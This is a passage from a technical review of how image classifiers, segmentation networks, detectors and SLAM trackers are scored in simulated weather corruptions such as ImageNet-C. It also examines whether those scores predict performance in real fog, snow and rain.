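CE(c) divides a model's errors by those of AlexNet, a network from 2012, because some corruptions are harder than others. The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average of CE(c) over the fifteen corruptions in ImageNet-C. A lower mCE is better, and AlexNet's is 100% by definition.

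To measure how much a model loses, they first subtract its error on clean images:

relative CE(c) = sum over s of [E(s, c) − E(clean)] for the model / the same sum for AlexNet.

Kamann and Rother adapted both measures to pixel labelling by replacing the error rate with 1 − mIoU. A tester could do the same for a detector with 1 − mAP.

Effective robustness compares a model with a whole population of others. The tester plots each model's accuracy in the weather against its held-out accuracy and fits a trend β through the points. For any model,

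effective robustness = accuracy in the weather − β(held-out accuracy).

A positive value means the model does better in simulated weather than its held-out accuracy predicts. The measure comes from work by Taori and colleagues on natural distribution shifts.

Two invented classifiers show how these measures can disagree. Classifier A is right on 90% of clear photographs and 50% of those with heavy snow. Classifier B is right on 70% and 36%. The reference model gets 50% of the clear photographs wrong and 80% of the snowy ones. Other models typically keep half their accuracy in this snow, so the trend predicts a snow accuracy of 45% for A and 35% for B.

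| Measure | A | B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in snow | 50% | 36% | A |
| Corruption error | 63% | 80% | A |
| Points lost | 40 | 34 | B |
| Relative corruption error | 133% | 113% | B |
| Effective robustness | +5 points | +1 point | A |

B loses fewer points than A partly because it started with a lower score. Retained performance also compares each model with itself, but A does better on it, keeping 56% of its score while B keeps 51%. Which model loses least therefore depends on whether the tester measures the loss in points or as a share of the starting score.

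Effective robustness also depends on the other models in the comparison. Suppose typical models lost 38 points in this snow whatever their clear-weather score. The trend would predict 52% for A and 32% for B, and their effective robustness would be −2 and +4 points. B would now be the better model by this measure, although neither classifier has changed. Anyone who reports effective robustness should therefore say which models produced the trend.

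### From AlexNet to ResNet-50

Hendrycks and Dietterich's 2019 results show the same disagreement in real networks. AlexNet mislabels 43.5% of clean ImageNet photographs. ResNet-50, a much deeper network, mislabels 23.9%, or 55% as many. The table gives the same comparison for the four weather effects, averaged over five severities. ResNet-50's errors and the points lost are calculated from the published ratios and AlexNet's errors.

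| Images | AlexNet errors | ResNet-50 errors | Corruption error | Points lost (AlexNet / ResNet-50) | Relative corruption error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 56.5% | 32% | 57% | 13 / 8 | 62% |
| Fog | 81.9% | 54% | 66% | 38 / 30 | 79% |
| Frost | 82.7% | 62% | 75% | 39 / 38 | 97% |
| Snow | 86.7% | 68% | 78% | 43 / 44 | 101% |

ResNet-50 makes fewer errors than AlexNet in every kind of weather, but its relative advantage is smaller in snow than on clean images. It makes 55% as many errors as AlexNet on clean images and 78% as many in snow. Some of this increase occurs because the ratio moves toward 100% as both error rates approach their maximum. If the snow were so dense that both networks could only guess, both would be wrong almost every time, however good ResNet-50 was in milder weather.

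Measuring robustness by points lost has the opposite bias. AlexNet starts with an accuracy of 56.5%, so it cannot lose more than 56.5 points, and it loses 43 in snow. ResNet-50 loses about as many from a starting accuracy of 76.1%, so it retains 43% of its accuracy, compared with only 24% for AlexNet. Almost anyone who had to use one of them in snow would choose ResNet-50, although its relative corruption error of 101% makes the two look equally robust.

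Over all fifteen corruptions, ResNet-50's mCE is 76.7%, while its average relative corruption error is 105.0%. Hendrycks and Dietterich conclude that the gains in corruption robustness from AlexNet to ResNet came mostly from higher accuracy, and that robustness in itself had barely changed. But over the four weather effects, the average relative corruption error is 85%, so ResNet-50 loses less accuracy than AlexNet in simulated weather. Noise, blur and the digital effects raise the overall average above 100%, especially elastic stretching (146%) and JPEG compression (132%). AlexNet loses only about 21 and 17 points of accuracy to those two, so a slightly larger loss for ResNet-50 produces a high ratio.

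Some later networks are more robust to corruption than their accuracy would suggest. DenseNet-121 mislabels 25.6% of clean images, slightly more than ResNet-50, but has a lower mCE (73.4%) and a lower average relative corruption error (92.8%). A tester who chose by held-out accuracy would therefore have picked ResNet-50, which does worse on corrupted images.

### A trend across hundreds of models

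The strongest evidence that held-out accuracy predicts accuracy in simulated weather comes from *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021). They trained more than 3,000 models, from simple statistical classifiers to deep networks, and tested them on ordinary images and on images that differed systematically from the training data. Many of the experiments used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, such as cars, cats and ships. When they plotted accuracy on foggy copies of the photographs against accuracy on the originals, 790 models fell almost exactly on a line.

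R², the share of the variation in shifted accuracy that the line accounts for, was 0.990 for fog and 0.940 for brightness. The relationship was also clearly linear for snow, frost and spatter. Changing a network's settings, training it for longer or giving it more photographs of the same kind almost always moved it along the fog line. For these images, a developer who improves held-out accuracy by ordinary means can expect better results in simulated fog too.

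The line is straight only after a change of scale. Miller and colleagues converted each accuracy with the probit function Φ⁻¹, which gives the point on a standard bell curve with that share of the area to its left. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 90% becomes 1.28 and 99% becomes 2.33. This stretches the scale near 100%, where a gain of one percentage point can remove a large part of the remaining errors.

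To explain the line, they analysed an artificial task with two classes of data, each scattered in a bell-shaped cloud around its own centre. The shift multiplies the distance between the centres by α and the width of the clouds by γ, and also moves the centres in a random direction. When each data point consists of many numbers, as an image does, simple linear classifiers come close to

Φ⁻¹(accuracy after the shift) = (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(accuracy before it).

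If α/γ is 0.5, a classifier with 90% accuracy drops to about 74% and one with 80% drops to about 66%, so the first is still more accurate. Guessing would give 50%.

The result holds only if the models have no information about the direction of the shift. An adversary who chooses the shift after inspecting the models can make their accuracies depart from the linear trend. Training data that already contains examples of the shift can also do this, and may put a model above the line. The theory also predicts a weaker linear fit when the shift adds a different pattern of variation from the one in the original images. Miller and colleagues checked this with random noise. R² was only 0.44 when they added independent noise to every pixel, but rose to 0.93 when they gave the noise the same statistical pattern as the CIFAR-10 photographs.

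Neighbouring pixels in photographs usually have similar values, so a network can score well on clean images whether or not it is sensitive to tiny differences between adjacent pixels. Noise added independently to each pixel probably reveals which networks are more sensitive. The fog in CIFAR-10-C consists of broad, cloudy patches, which may be one reason it barely changes the models' ranking.

The relation can even reverse, so that models with higher held-out accuracy do worse after the shift. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, found that this can happen when data is noisy and has many "nuisance" features, which have nothing to do with the correct answer. They also proved a lower bound on a linear classifier's error after the shift under such conditions. A developer whose annotators have made many mistakes should therefore be more cautious about relying on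 the trend.

### Exceptions on the road

CIFAR-10 photographs are 32 pixels wide and usually show one object, so they differ greatly from street scenes. Kamann and Rother tested models on Cityscapes, which is closer to the company's problem, and concluded that for pixel labelling, robustness increases with clear-weather performance in most cases.

To check how far this holds for each kind of weather, the table gives rank correlations calculated from their published scores for twelve segmentation networks. Each correlation is between the networks' mIoU in clear weather and their mIoU under the effect. A value of 1 means the networks rank in the same order in both conditions, and 0 means the two orders are unrelated.

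| Effect | Rank correlation with clear-weather mIoU |
|---|---|
| Brightness | 0.93 |
| Fog | 0.65 |
| Frost | 0.48 |
| Snow | 0.38 |

PSPNet has a large influence on the result for fog. It ranks second of the twelve networks in clear weather but second from last in fog. Without it, the correlation in fog would be 0.95, so held-out accuracy predicts the fog ranking of the other eleven very well. Nothing in PSPNet's clear-weather score identifies it as the exception.

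The ranking changes more in snow. GSCNN, the best network in clear weather and in fog, ranks seventh. MobileNet-V2, a small network designed for phones, scores almost nine points below GSCNN in clear weather but slightly above it in snow (13.7 against 12.4). Differences between scores this low matter little in practice.

Kamann and Rother also found a case where optimizing for clear-weather performance seems to have made a model less robust. An automated search produced the Dense Prediction Cell, an optional part of the DeepLabv3+ network, by looking for the design with the best results on clean images. When they replaced the standard part with this cell and retrained the network, performance on corrupted images fell significantly. The search did not test designs on corrupted images, so it could not screen out those that fail in bad conditions.

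Tremblay and colleagues tested six segmentation networks. ESPNet was among the top three in clear weather, but it lost 85% of its score in simulated rain of 200 mm an hour and fell to last place. A network that lost 60% of its score would have tied with ESPNet in that rain if it had started with only three eighths of ESPNet's clear-weather score.

Rain of 200 mm an hour is rare, and the networks may rank differently in ordinary rain. Tremblay and colleagues plotted each network's score against the rainfall rate, and some of the curves cross. At rates below a crossing point, the network with the higher clear-weather score is still the better choice. A tester who runs only the heaviest setting would reject that network, even for a city where such rain hardly ever falls.

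### Equal held-out scores, different results

PSPNet and ESPNet differ in design from the networks that overtook them. D'Amour and colleagues compared networks of the same design. They trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet fifty times, changing only the random seed. They also took BiT, a larger network already trained on about 300 million images, and trained it further on ImageNet thirty times, with different seeds and starting values for this last stage. They tested all eighty networks on ImageNet-C at the highest severity. The table gives each group's average accuracy, with the standard deviation in brackets.

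| Images | ResNet-50 (50 networks) | BiT (30 networks) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| Low contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Pixelation | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |

The fifty copies of ResNet-50 had nearly the same accuracy on clean images, but their scores varied more than twenty times as much on pixelated ones. If the scores on pixelated images follow a bell curve, the best and worst copies were probably about 11 points apart. Within each group of networks, D'Amour and colleagues found that the correlations between accuracy on clean and corrupted images were too weak to distinguish from zero with this number of networks.

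Underspecification means that the training data and the held-out score leave some of a network's behaviour undetermined. Large-scale training doesn't remove the problem. BiT was far more accurate than ResNet-50 on every kind of image, but its copies varied more than ResNet-50's on low-contrast images.

The published accuracies do not include fog, snow or rain. The closest condition is low contrast, because the ImageNet-C fog also reduces contrast. Accuracy at low contrast had a standard deviation of 1.9 points across the thirty BiT networks, so the best and worst were probably about 8 points apart. Accuracy in fog probably also varies between networks, but the size of that variation is a guess until someone measures it.

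These results are compatible with the nearly perfect line in *Accuracy on the Line* because Miller and colleagues compared models with a very wide range of accuracies, while D'Amour and colleagues compared models with almost the same held-out accuracy. Suppose that each extra point of held-out accuracy adds 1.5 points in fog on average, and that individual models deviate from this trend by a standard deviation of 1 point. If two models differ by 2 points on held-out images, the more accurate one has about a 98% chance of also being better in fog, but this chance falls to about 58% if they differ by 0.2 points.

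Developers often choose between models with very similar held-out accuracy. They may train the same detector several times and keep the copy with the highest held-out score, perhaps by a tenth of a point. This barely helps them find the copy that performs best in fog. Testing every copy on the same foggy images takes little compute compared with training them. Each fog score applies only to the copy tested, so if the developer later retrains the detector with a new seed, the old score is only an estimate for the new copy.

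### Does the relation hold for foundation models?

Foundation models complicate the comparison because they have learned from images outside the dataset used to measure held-out accuracy. In 2021, Miller and colleagues tested some early examples, which were networks pretrained on ImageNet and then trained further on another task. On new photographs in the style of CIFAR-10 and on satellite images, these networks scored higher than networks without pretraining both before and after the shift, but the same line related the two scores for both groups. On photographs from wildlife cameras, the pretrained networks followed a different line.

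CLIP, trained on 400 million images with captions, can classify photographs by matching them to class names. Without any training on CIFAR-10, it scored slightly above the usual line, so its effective robustness was positive. This fits the theory, since such broad training data may well contain examples of the shift. It also fits the objection in *LAION-C* to testing web-trained models on ImageNet-C.

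Among newer segmentation models, those that score higher on ordinary photographs mostly also score higher in simulated weather. In the 2026 results of Yin and colleagues on photographs with generated weather, CATSeg scored higher than Mask2Former and PSPNet both with and without the weather. The number of points each model lost was less consistent. On the PASCAL VOC photographs, CATSeg lost the least of the three (2.1 points). On COCO, the 2017 PSPNet lost the least (5.2 points, against 6.0 for CATSeg), but it still scored more than 14 points below CATSeg in the weather.

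How a foundation model is trained can greatly affect how much performance it loses on corrupted images. *REOBench* (2025) tested models for satellite and aerial images. Models trained to fill in hidden parts of images lost more than 20% on average when classifying corrupted scenes, while those trained on images and text together lost less than 10% in most cases. The difference was smaller for segmentation and detection, so a developer of a pedestrian detector can't assume that an advantage in classification will carry over to detection.

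*Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (2026) measured how far a perturbation spreads out the embeddings of an image in CLIP and DINOv2, the predecessor of DINOv3. Accuracy fell roughly linearly as this spread increased. Glass blur reduced CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet by 9.4%, and frost reduced DINOv2's accuracy on photographs of food by 3.3%. A developer could use the spread to find out which effects are likely to harm a particular model before paying for labels. But the relation is between perturbations, not models, so a developer choosing between two models still needs their scores in the same weather.

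DriveBench showed that vision-language models can make poor use of the image, and this problem can also distort a comparison of losses. *Response Wide Shut?* (2025) tested such models at several stages, from the network that processes the image to the final text answer. Much of the visual information did not reach the answer, even with clean images. The damage from snow, noise and blur did not fully reach it either, which made the answers look robust.

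### How the choice of test changes the ranking

Two networks in the 2019 ImageNet-C results show how much robustness rankings depend on which corruptions are included. VGG-19 makes fewer errors than ResNet-18 on clean images (27.6% against 30.2%), but its mean corruption error (mCE) is higher, and therefore worse.

| Corruption error | VGG-19 | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|
| All fifteen corruptions (mCE) | 88.9% | 84.7% |
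| Snow | 89% | 86% |
| Frost | 86% | 84% |
| Fog | 75% | 78% |
| Brightness | 68% | 69% |
| Average of the four weather effects | 79.5% | 79.3% |
| Pixelation | 102% | 80% |

ResNet-18 does clearly better than VGG-19 on average across all fifteen corruptions, and pixelation contributes more to its lead than any other effect. The two models are almost equal on the weather group as a whole, but VGG-19 is the better choice for a foggy harbour and ResNet-18 for a town with long, snowy winters. A developer who relied on the mCE would choose ResNet-18 for both, largely because of pixelation, which is unrelated to weather.

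Some researchers choose corruptions that suit their purpose. *Response Wide Shut?* focuses on those that affect vision-language models more, because these models cope well with many of the common ones. Its average loss is therefore higher than it would be over a standard list. *On the Domain Robustness of Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2025) asked the language model GPT-4o ten times to pick the relevant corruptions for each field of use, and kept the majority choice. For a car maker, an engineer with weather records could probably draw up an equally good list quickly. In that paper's tests, larger transformer models were the most robust overall, but the benefits of sharper input images and finer image patches varied from field to field.

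Dividing by AlexNet's errors also affects the ranking, because it gives some corruptions more weight than others. AlexNet mislabels 56.5% of brightened images and 86.7% of snowy ones, so removing ten points of error lowers a model's corruption error by 17.7 points for brightness but only 11.5 for snow. If one model has errors of 30% under changed brightness and 70% in snow, and another has 38% and 61%, the second has the lower average error (49.5% against 50%) but the first has the lower average corruption error (66.9% against 68.8%). *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) reports both averages, so readers can at least check whether they rank models the same way.

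An average over severities can also hide changes in how models rank. In the snow results of *WeatherReasonSeg*, Seg-R1 has a higher average over the three severities than LISA (39.1 against 38.3), although LISA is better in both light and heavy snow.

Published averages may not cover the same conditions. Kamann and Rother averaged noise over the three mildest levels and the weather effects over all five, so their noise scores look better than they would in a full test. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* mentions that researchers have used slightly different procedures to prepare the ImageNet-C images. A difference of one or two points between mCE values from separate papers may therefore come from the image processing. A developer comparing two models should run both on the same altered files.

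## Do results in simulated weather predict results in real weather?

Results in simulated weather are a good guide to which models do best in some kinds of real weather but a poor guide in others, and they don't reliably predict the models' scores. Among segmentation networks, scores in simulated snow correlated strongly with scores in real snow, but scores in simulated fog correlated only weakly with scores in real fog. There is much less evidence about rain.

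The company may want to use simulated rain to predict its detector's score in real rain, its ranking against a rival, or the kind of mistakes it will make. Suppose its detector scores 75 mAP on clear photographs and 60 on copies with added rain, while a rival scores 52 on the same copies. The company may hope for a score of about 60 in the customer's city, or only that its detector will still beat the rival in real rain. The ranking can hold even if the simulated rain is too mild, as long as it is too mild for both detectors. But if the detector overlooks distant pedestrians in simulated rain and mistakes reflections for people in real rain, the two scores could agree and the engineers would still work on the wrong fault.

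### Segmentation networks on ACDC

Checking these predictions requires labelled photographs of real bad weather. Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool, who also made Foggy Cityscapes, published ACDC for this purpose in 2021. Its bad-weather and night photographs have pixel labels, and each comes with a clear-weather photograph of the same place.

The clear photographs matter because ACDC shows different streets from Cityscapes, through a different camera, so a network trained on Cityscapes may score lower on ACDC even in good weather. Suppose it scores 80 on Cityscapes, 70 on clear ACDC scenes and 50 on snowy ones. Snow then accounts for 20 of the 30 lost points, but a tester who skips the clear scenes would attribute all 30 to snow.

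In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) compared simulated and real conditions for segmentation networks trained on Cityscapes. They list 26 combinations of network design and backbone (the part that extracts features from the image), from UNet (2015) to InternImage (2023). They ran the networks on Cityscapes photographs altered with the fifteen ImageNet-C corruptions at severity 3, and on the real photographs in ACDC. They then calculated the Pearson correlation between the two sets of mIoU scores, where 1 means the pairs of scores lie exactly on a rising line and 0 means no linear relation.

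The table gives the correlations between simulated and real scores. The other two columns are calculated from these correlations, assuming that the 26 networks are independent and their scores roughly follow a bell curve. The last column gives the chance that, of two randomly chosen networks, the one with the higher simulated score also has the higher real score. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

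| Simulated condition | Real condition | Correlation | 95% interval | Chance of picking the better network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of fifteen corruptions | All of ACDC | 0.76 | 0.53 to 0.89 | 77% |
| Snow | Snow | 0.87 | 0.72 to 0.94 | 83% |
| Frost | Fog | 0.68 | 0.40 to 0.85 | 74% |
| Fog | Fog | 0.35 | −0.04 to 0.65 | 61% |
| Brightness | Night | 0.27 | −0.13 to 0.60 | 59% |

ImageNet-C snow harmed mostly the same networks as real snow, which is surprising because the simulated snow is a crude pattern that leaves the road uncovered. Agnihotri and colleagues note that it looks different from real snow to a human observer. Simulated images can therefore be useful for ranking models even when they look unrealistic.

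The fog and night results are weak enough to be compatible with no relation between simulated and real conditions. Both simulations have an obvious fault. The ImageNet-C fog does not vary with distance, and the brightness corruption makes the photograph lighter, while night makes it darker and adds headlights and sensor noise.

Simulated frost predicted results in real fog better than simulated fog did. Agnihotri and colleagues suggest that the simulated frost, a semi-transparent picture of ice laid over the photograph, may affect a network in a similar way to fog. The difference could also be partly due to chance, since the two intervals overlap. Either way, testers can't assume that simulated fog is the best available predictor of results in real fog.

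Using each network's worst score across the fifteen corruptions instead of its mean gave a slightly higher correlation with ACDC. Replacing mIoU with other scores made little difference. The correlations were 0.78 to 0.86 for accuracy averaged over classes and 0.69 to 0.77 for the share of pixels labelled correctly.

The main gap for the company with the rainy city is that none of the fifteen corruptions is rain, although ACDC contains real rain. Agnihotri and colleagues also tested only severity level 3, because they considered level 1 too weak and level 5 too strong, and they say it would be useful to compare severities in future work. They did not test fog that thickens with distance, as in Foggy Cityscapes, so the correlation of 0.35 is not evidence against that dataset.

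They conclude that researchers no longer need to collect photographs of such shifts in the wild. This goes too far, because the correlation can be high even when simulated scores are far from real ones. If three networks score 60, 50 and 40 in simulated snow and 35, 30 and 25 in real snow, the correlation is 1, but every simulated score is at least 15 points too high. A developer who used the simulated scores to judge whether each network reaches 50 in real snow would be wrong about two of the three.

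The study gives little evidence on whether simulated and real weather cause the same kinds of failure. It shows one network's label maps for a few snowy and foggy scenes, both real and simulated, and describes the trends as very similar. A stronger test would compare the scores for each class, because the two mIoU scores could be equal even if simulated snow mostly ruins the labels for cars and real snow mostly ruins those for pavements.

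### Do the simulated scores add anything to the clean scores?

A correlation of 0.76 does not prove that the corruptions capture anything about bad weather, because better networks tend to score higher on almost every set of images. Two sets can therefore produce similar rankings without having much else in common. The following four invented networks show how strong this effect can be.

| Network | Clear | Simulated fog | Real fog |
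|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 50 | 45 |
| B | 80 | 40 | 45 |
| C | 70 | 40 | 35 |
| D | 70 | 30 | 35 |

The correlation between scores in simulated fog and scores in real fog is 0.71, close to the published 0.76. But clear-weather scores alone predict the real-fog scores perfectly, and the simulated-fog scores only add errors. They rank model A above B and model C above D, although the models in each pair score the same in real fog.

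A partial correlation measures what remains after removing the influence of the clear score. Let S be the simulated score, R the real score and C the clear score, and write r(S,R) for the correlation between S and R. The partial correlation is

[r(S,R) − r(S,C) · r(R,C)] / √[(1 − r(S,C)²) · (1 − r(R,C)²)].

If the clear score had a correlation of 0.6 with each of the others, controlling for it would shrink the published 0.76 to 0.62, and the corruptions would still be quite informative. At 0.8 it would shrink to 0.33, and at 0.87 to almost zero. Agnihotri and colleagues do not control for clear scores, so their results don't show which case applies.

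The case that simulation adds information beyond clear-weather scores is strongest for snow. The correlation of 0.87 between simulated and real snow would still be 0.63 after correcting for clear-weather scores, if those had a correlation of 0.8 with both snow scores. In Kamann and Rother's 2020 results, clear-weather scores had a rank correlation of only 0.38 with scores in simulated snow. If that also holds for the newer networks, general quality can't explain most of the agreement between simulated and real snow. But the two studies used different networks, and the later one covered a much wider range. Newer designs may do better than older ones in both kinds of snow, which would produce a high correlation without helping a developer choose between two new designs.

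To check whether simulation helps predict how their own models perform in real weather, testers can predict the real-weather scores twice, once from the clear-weather scores alone and once from the clear-weather and simulated scores together. If the second prediction is no more accurate, the simulation has added nothing to the ranking of the models.

### The dispute over ImageNet corruptions

Taori, Dave and colleagues made this correction for image classification in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020), which evaluated 204 ImageNet models in 213 test conditions. They call a shift synthetic if it comes from modifying existing images, and natural if the images are unmodified. Their synthetic conditions include 38 corruptions, among them simulated fog and snow. Their natural conditions include ImageNetV2, a newer set of photographs collected by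 repeating the procedure behind the ImageNet test set, and ObjectNet, which shows objects in varied scenes.

Clean accuracy predicted accuracy on the natural sets very well. Among models without special robustness training, it explained nearly all of the variation on ImageNetV2 (R² of 1.00) and 95% on ObjectNet. A corruption score could therefore be useful only if it explained why some other models depart from this trend.

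Taori and colleagues compared each specially trained model's effective robustness, which is accuracy beyond what clean accuracy predicts, on the corruptions and on ImageNetV2. The correlation was 0.24, so effective robustness on the corruptions accounted for only about 6% of the variation on ImageNetV2. For adversarial attacks, the correlation was −0.05. Several models did much better on corrupted images than their clean accuracy predicted, but little or no better on ImageNetV2.

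This is strong evidence that a good ImageNet-C score does not imply robustness in general, but it is weaker evidence about weather, because none of the natural sets consists of photographs taken in rain, fog or snow. The photographs in ImageNetV2 differ only subtly from those in ImageNet, and there is no obvious reason why robustness to simulated snow should help a model classify them. The company wants to use results in simulated rain to predict results in real rain, and those two conditions are much more alike.

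Taori and colleagues also allow that scores on single corruptions may predict robustness to natural shifts better than the average across corruptions does. Brightness and Gaussian blur, for instance, were more closely related to some of the natural shifts than other corruptions were. But models trained on images with those two effects gained little effective robustness on the same shifts. A corruption score can thus be a useful predictor but lose its value once developers train on that corruption.

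*The Many Faces of Robustness* (2020) replied to the sceptics with a closer match between simulated and real conditions. It tested models on photographs that were blurry when taken, and every method that improved results on ImageNet-C also improved results on these. *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021) repeated the argument and explained that the 1,000 photographs came from Flickr, found by searching for the name of an ImageNet class together with the word "blurry".

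The four methods were larger models, self-attention (a network component that relates distant parts of an image), more varied alterations of the training images, and pretraining on additional data. All four helped with simulated corruptions and real blur. According to *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks*, only larger models and varied alterations also helped on ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, sculptures and other artistic renditions. This suggests that results on simulated corruptions predict results in real conditions that damage an image in a similar way, but are less useful for predicting the effects of other changes.

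The reply is less convincing as a defence of simulated weather. Real blur is probably easier to imitate than real rain, because blurring a sharp photograph is close to what a badly focused lens does. The comparison also shows only whether each method helped, not by how much. Larger and pretrained models usually do better on clean photographs too, so their gains on blurry ones may again reflect general quality.

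### Choosing corruptions that predict better

Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, asked whether robustness to a different selection of corruptions would better predict robustness to natural shifts. They started with 40 candidates and measured how much each pair overlapped. Two corruptions overlap if training a network on one makes it more robust to the other. An algorithm then sorted the candidates into six categories. Five roughly correspond to spatial changes, blur, lighting, fine-grained artefacts and colour, and the sixth is a mixture.

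The categories were checked by measuring how much accuracy 21 models lost under each corruption. The losses from two corruptions had an average correlation of 0.67 when both were in the same category and 0.10 when they were in different categories. A model's resistance to one kind of blur therefore helps predict its resistance to other kinds, but is of very little use for predicting its resistance to changes in colour.

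Laugros and colleagues then generated thousands of random benchmarks from these categories. For each one, they calculated the correlation between the models' losses on the benchmark and on five natural sets, including ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet.

| Benchmark | Number of corruptions | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 categories, 3 corruptions from each | 6 | 0.668 |
| 3 categories, 2 from each | 6 | 0.694 |
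| 6 categories, 1 from each | 6 | 0.716 |
| 6 categories, 2 from each | 12 | 0.740 |
| 6 categories, 3 from each | 18 | 0.748 |

When the number of corruptions was fixed at six, covering more categories improved the prediction. Adding more corruptions from each category improved it a little further. Spreading the corruptions evenly across categories also helped. When Laugros and colleagues replaced corruptions so that some categories had many more than others, the average for the twelve-corruption benchmarks fell from 0.740 to 0.680 in the most uneven group.

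ImageNet-C and a related benchmark, ImageNet-P, both had lower average correlations than the largest balanced benchmarks, and the better of the two averaged 0.702. On ImageNetV2, however, the two did better, with correlations of 0.86 and 0.92, against 0.79 for the balanced benchmarks. Laugros and colleagues could not explain this reversal.

These correlations seem to contradict the 0.24 that Taori and colleagues found for ImageNetV2. The two studies used different models, but how they measured robustness probably matters more. Laugros and colleagues used the accuracy points lost, which they say are comparable only between models with similar clean accuracy. They state that their models meet this condition, although the list runs from the small ResNet-18 to a very large ResNeXt-101. Taori and colleagues removed the trend with clean accuracy before calculating their correlation. Much of the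 high correlation that Laugros and colleagues found may therefore come from differences in clean accuracy.

Neither study included a weather set, and a developer who expects rain doesn't need to test for artistic renditions or changes of colour. But the finding about balance may still be relevant, because rain can darken the scene, wet the road, put drops on the lens and add streaks and haze all at once. Five settings of the same streak program cover only one or two of these changes. A test with fewer rainfall rates and a separate version for lens drops and wet roads might well predict real results better, though someone would have to check this against real rain.

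### Tracking a camera's position

In *Failure or Drift?*, Thomas, Agnihotri and Keuper (2026) tested whether tests in simulated weather lead to the same choice of system as tests in real weather. They studied monocular SLAM (simultaneous localisation and mapping), in which a program works out the path of a single moving camera from its video. They compared ORB-SLAM2, which follows distinctive points chosen by fixed rules, with DPVO and DROID-SLAM, which use neural networks to match parts of successive frames.

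For the simulated conditions, they altered one KITTI drive in 115 ways. Of these, 65 were whole-image effects such as brightness and snow, 35 were effects such as fog and rain that mostly account for scene depth or other physical structure, and 15 were combinations such as rain with a change of contrast. They scored each tracker by the typical distance between its estimated positions and the true ones, after rotating, shifting and rescaling the estimated path to match the true path as closely as possible.

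The type of simulation determined which neural tracker usually had the smaller error. DPVO did better in 30 of 43 comparisons with whole-image effects, but DROID-SLAM did better in all 33 with the more physical effects and in 14 of 15 with the combinations.

Thomas and colleagues then compared the combined effects with real drives from 4Seasons, a collection of outdoor recordings in different weather and light. Each cell in the table shows which tracker had the smaller error and the difference in metres.

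| Simulated condition | Lead in simulation | Real condition | Lead on the real drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain with contrast | DROID-SLAM, 18.0 | Rainy afternoon | DROID-SLAM, 16.4 |
| Fog with contrast | DROID-SLAM, 2.3 | Cloudy winter morning | DROID-SLAM, 5.2 |
| Brightness with contrast | DROID-SLAM, 5.5 | Cloudy evening | DPVO, 10.9 |

The models ranked in the same order in simulated and real conditions for rain and winter, but in the opposite order for the evening. The leading model's margin was similar in simulated and real rain, but this is probably a coincidence, since the real and simulated drives had different routes, cameras and speeds. Thomas and colleagues warn that these differences make the absolute errors incomparable, and that none of the simulated conditions predicted the error on the real drives.

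Two matches out of three are also weak support for the simulation. Random guessing between two trackers would get at least two of the three conditions right half the time. Each real condition consists of a single drive, and which tracker does better depends on the route even in good weather. On unaltered KITTI videos, DPVO was much better on one drive and DROID-SLAM on another. The route could therefore explain both the reversal in the evening and the agreement in rain. For example, if DROID-SLAM also leads on the rainy route in clear weather, its lead in the rain is no evidence that the simulation captured the effect of rain.

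The study is more informative about kinds of failure, at least within the simulation. ORB-SLAM2 returned a usable path in only 62 of 101 altered videos. The neural trackers returned one every time, but under the more physical effects their positions were often more than 100 metres off. A car can switch to another sensor when a tracker stops, but it gets no such warning when a tracker continues with wrong positions. A test that reported only the average error of completed runs would leave out ORB-SLAM2's failures.

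Higher severity did not always make tracking harder. In the more physical rain simulation, DROID-SLAM's error fell from 111.9 metres at level 1 to 87.9 at level 5. Thomas and colleagues explain that the rain changes which parts of the image the tracker can use, which leads it to a different path, and they do not conclude that heavy rain helps. A developer therefore can't assume that a tracker that passes at level 5 would also pass at level 2, or use the severity level to estimate the error in a real storm.

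### The same detector in real and simulated rain

Tremblay and colleagues tested the same models in real and simulated rain on nuScenes, which allows a rough comparison of scores. They evaluated detection and depth estimation on 1,000 clear and 609 rainy photographs. The photographs had no pixel labels, so the researchers labelled 25 clear and 25 rainy ones by hand to test segmentation.

| Task | Model | Clear | Real rain | Change |
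|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection (mAP) | YOLOv2 | 32.5 | 16.3 | 50% retained |
| Segmentation (average precision) | PSPNet | 40.8 | 18.7 | 46% retained |
| Depth estimation (squared relative error) | Monodepth2 | 2.96 | 3.53 | 19% more error |

The paper gives two sets of scores for the detector. The text and a later table give the figures above, while an earlier table gives 24.7 in clear weather and 11.1 in rain. The figures above are more likely to be right, because the same detector scored 34.6 on other clear nuScenes photographs. The detector lost about half its score in both sets, so the discrepancy hardly affects the conclusion.

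The 22-point drop in the segmentation score was measured on two groups of only 25 images. If scores for single images typically varied by 15 points around the average, the difference between the groups would have a standard error of about 4 points, and chance alone would be unlikely to produce a drop this large. But PSPNet was trained on Cityscapes, so the camera and streets were unfamiliar to it even without rain. The clear and rainy photographs also show different places. In the detection test, all 609 rainy photographs come from just 15 scenes, so a few unusually difficult streets could have lowered the score.

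These reservations apply to the next table, which compares detection scores in real rain with those from the physical rain program and from its hybrid with CycleGAN.

| Condition | Clear | Rain | Retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real rain | 32.5 | 16.3 | 50% |
| Physical simulation, 200 mm/h | 34.6 | 20.4 | 59% |
| Hybrid simulation, 100 mm/h | 34.6 | 7.5 | 22% |

The physical simulation at 200 mm an hour, an extreme storm, reduced the detector's performance less than real photographs in which no falling rain was visible. The hybrid at 100 mm an hour reduced it far more than those photographs did. A tester would therefore have been too optimistic about this detector using the physical simulation and much too pessimistic using the hybrid at that rate.

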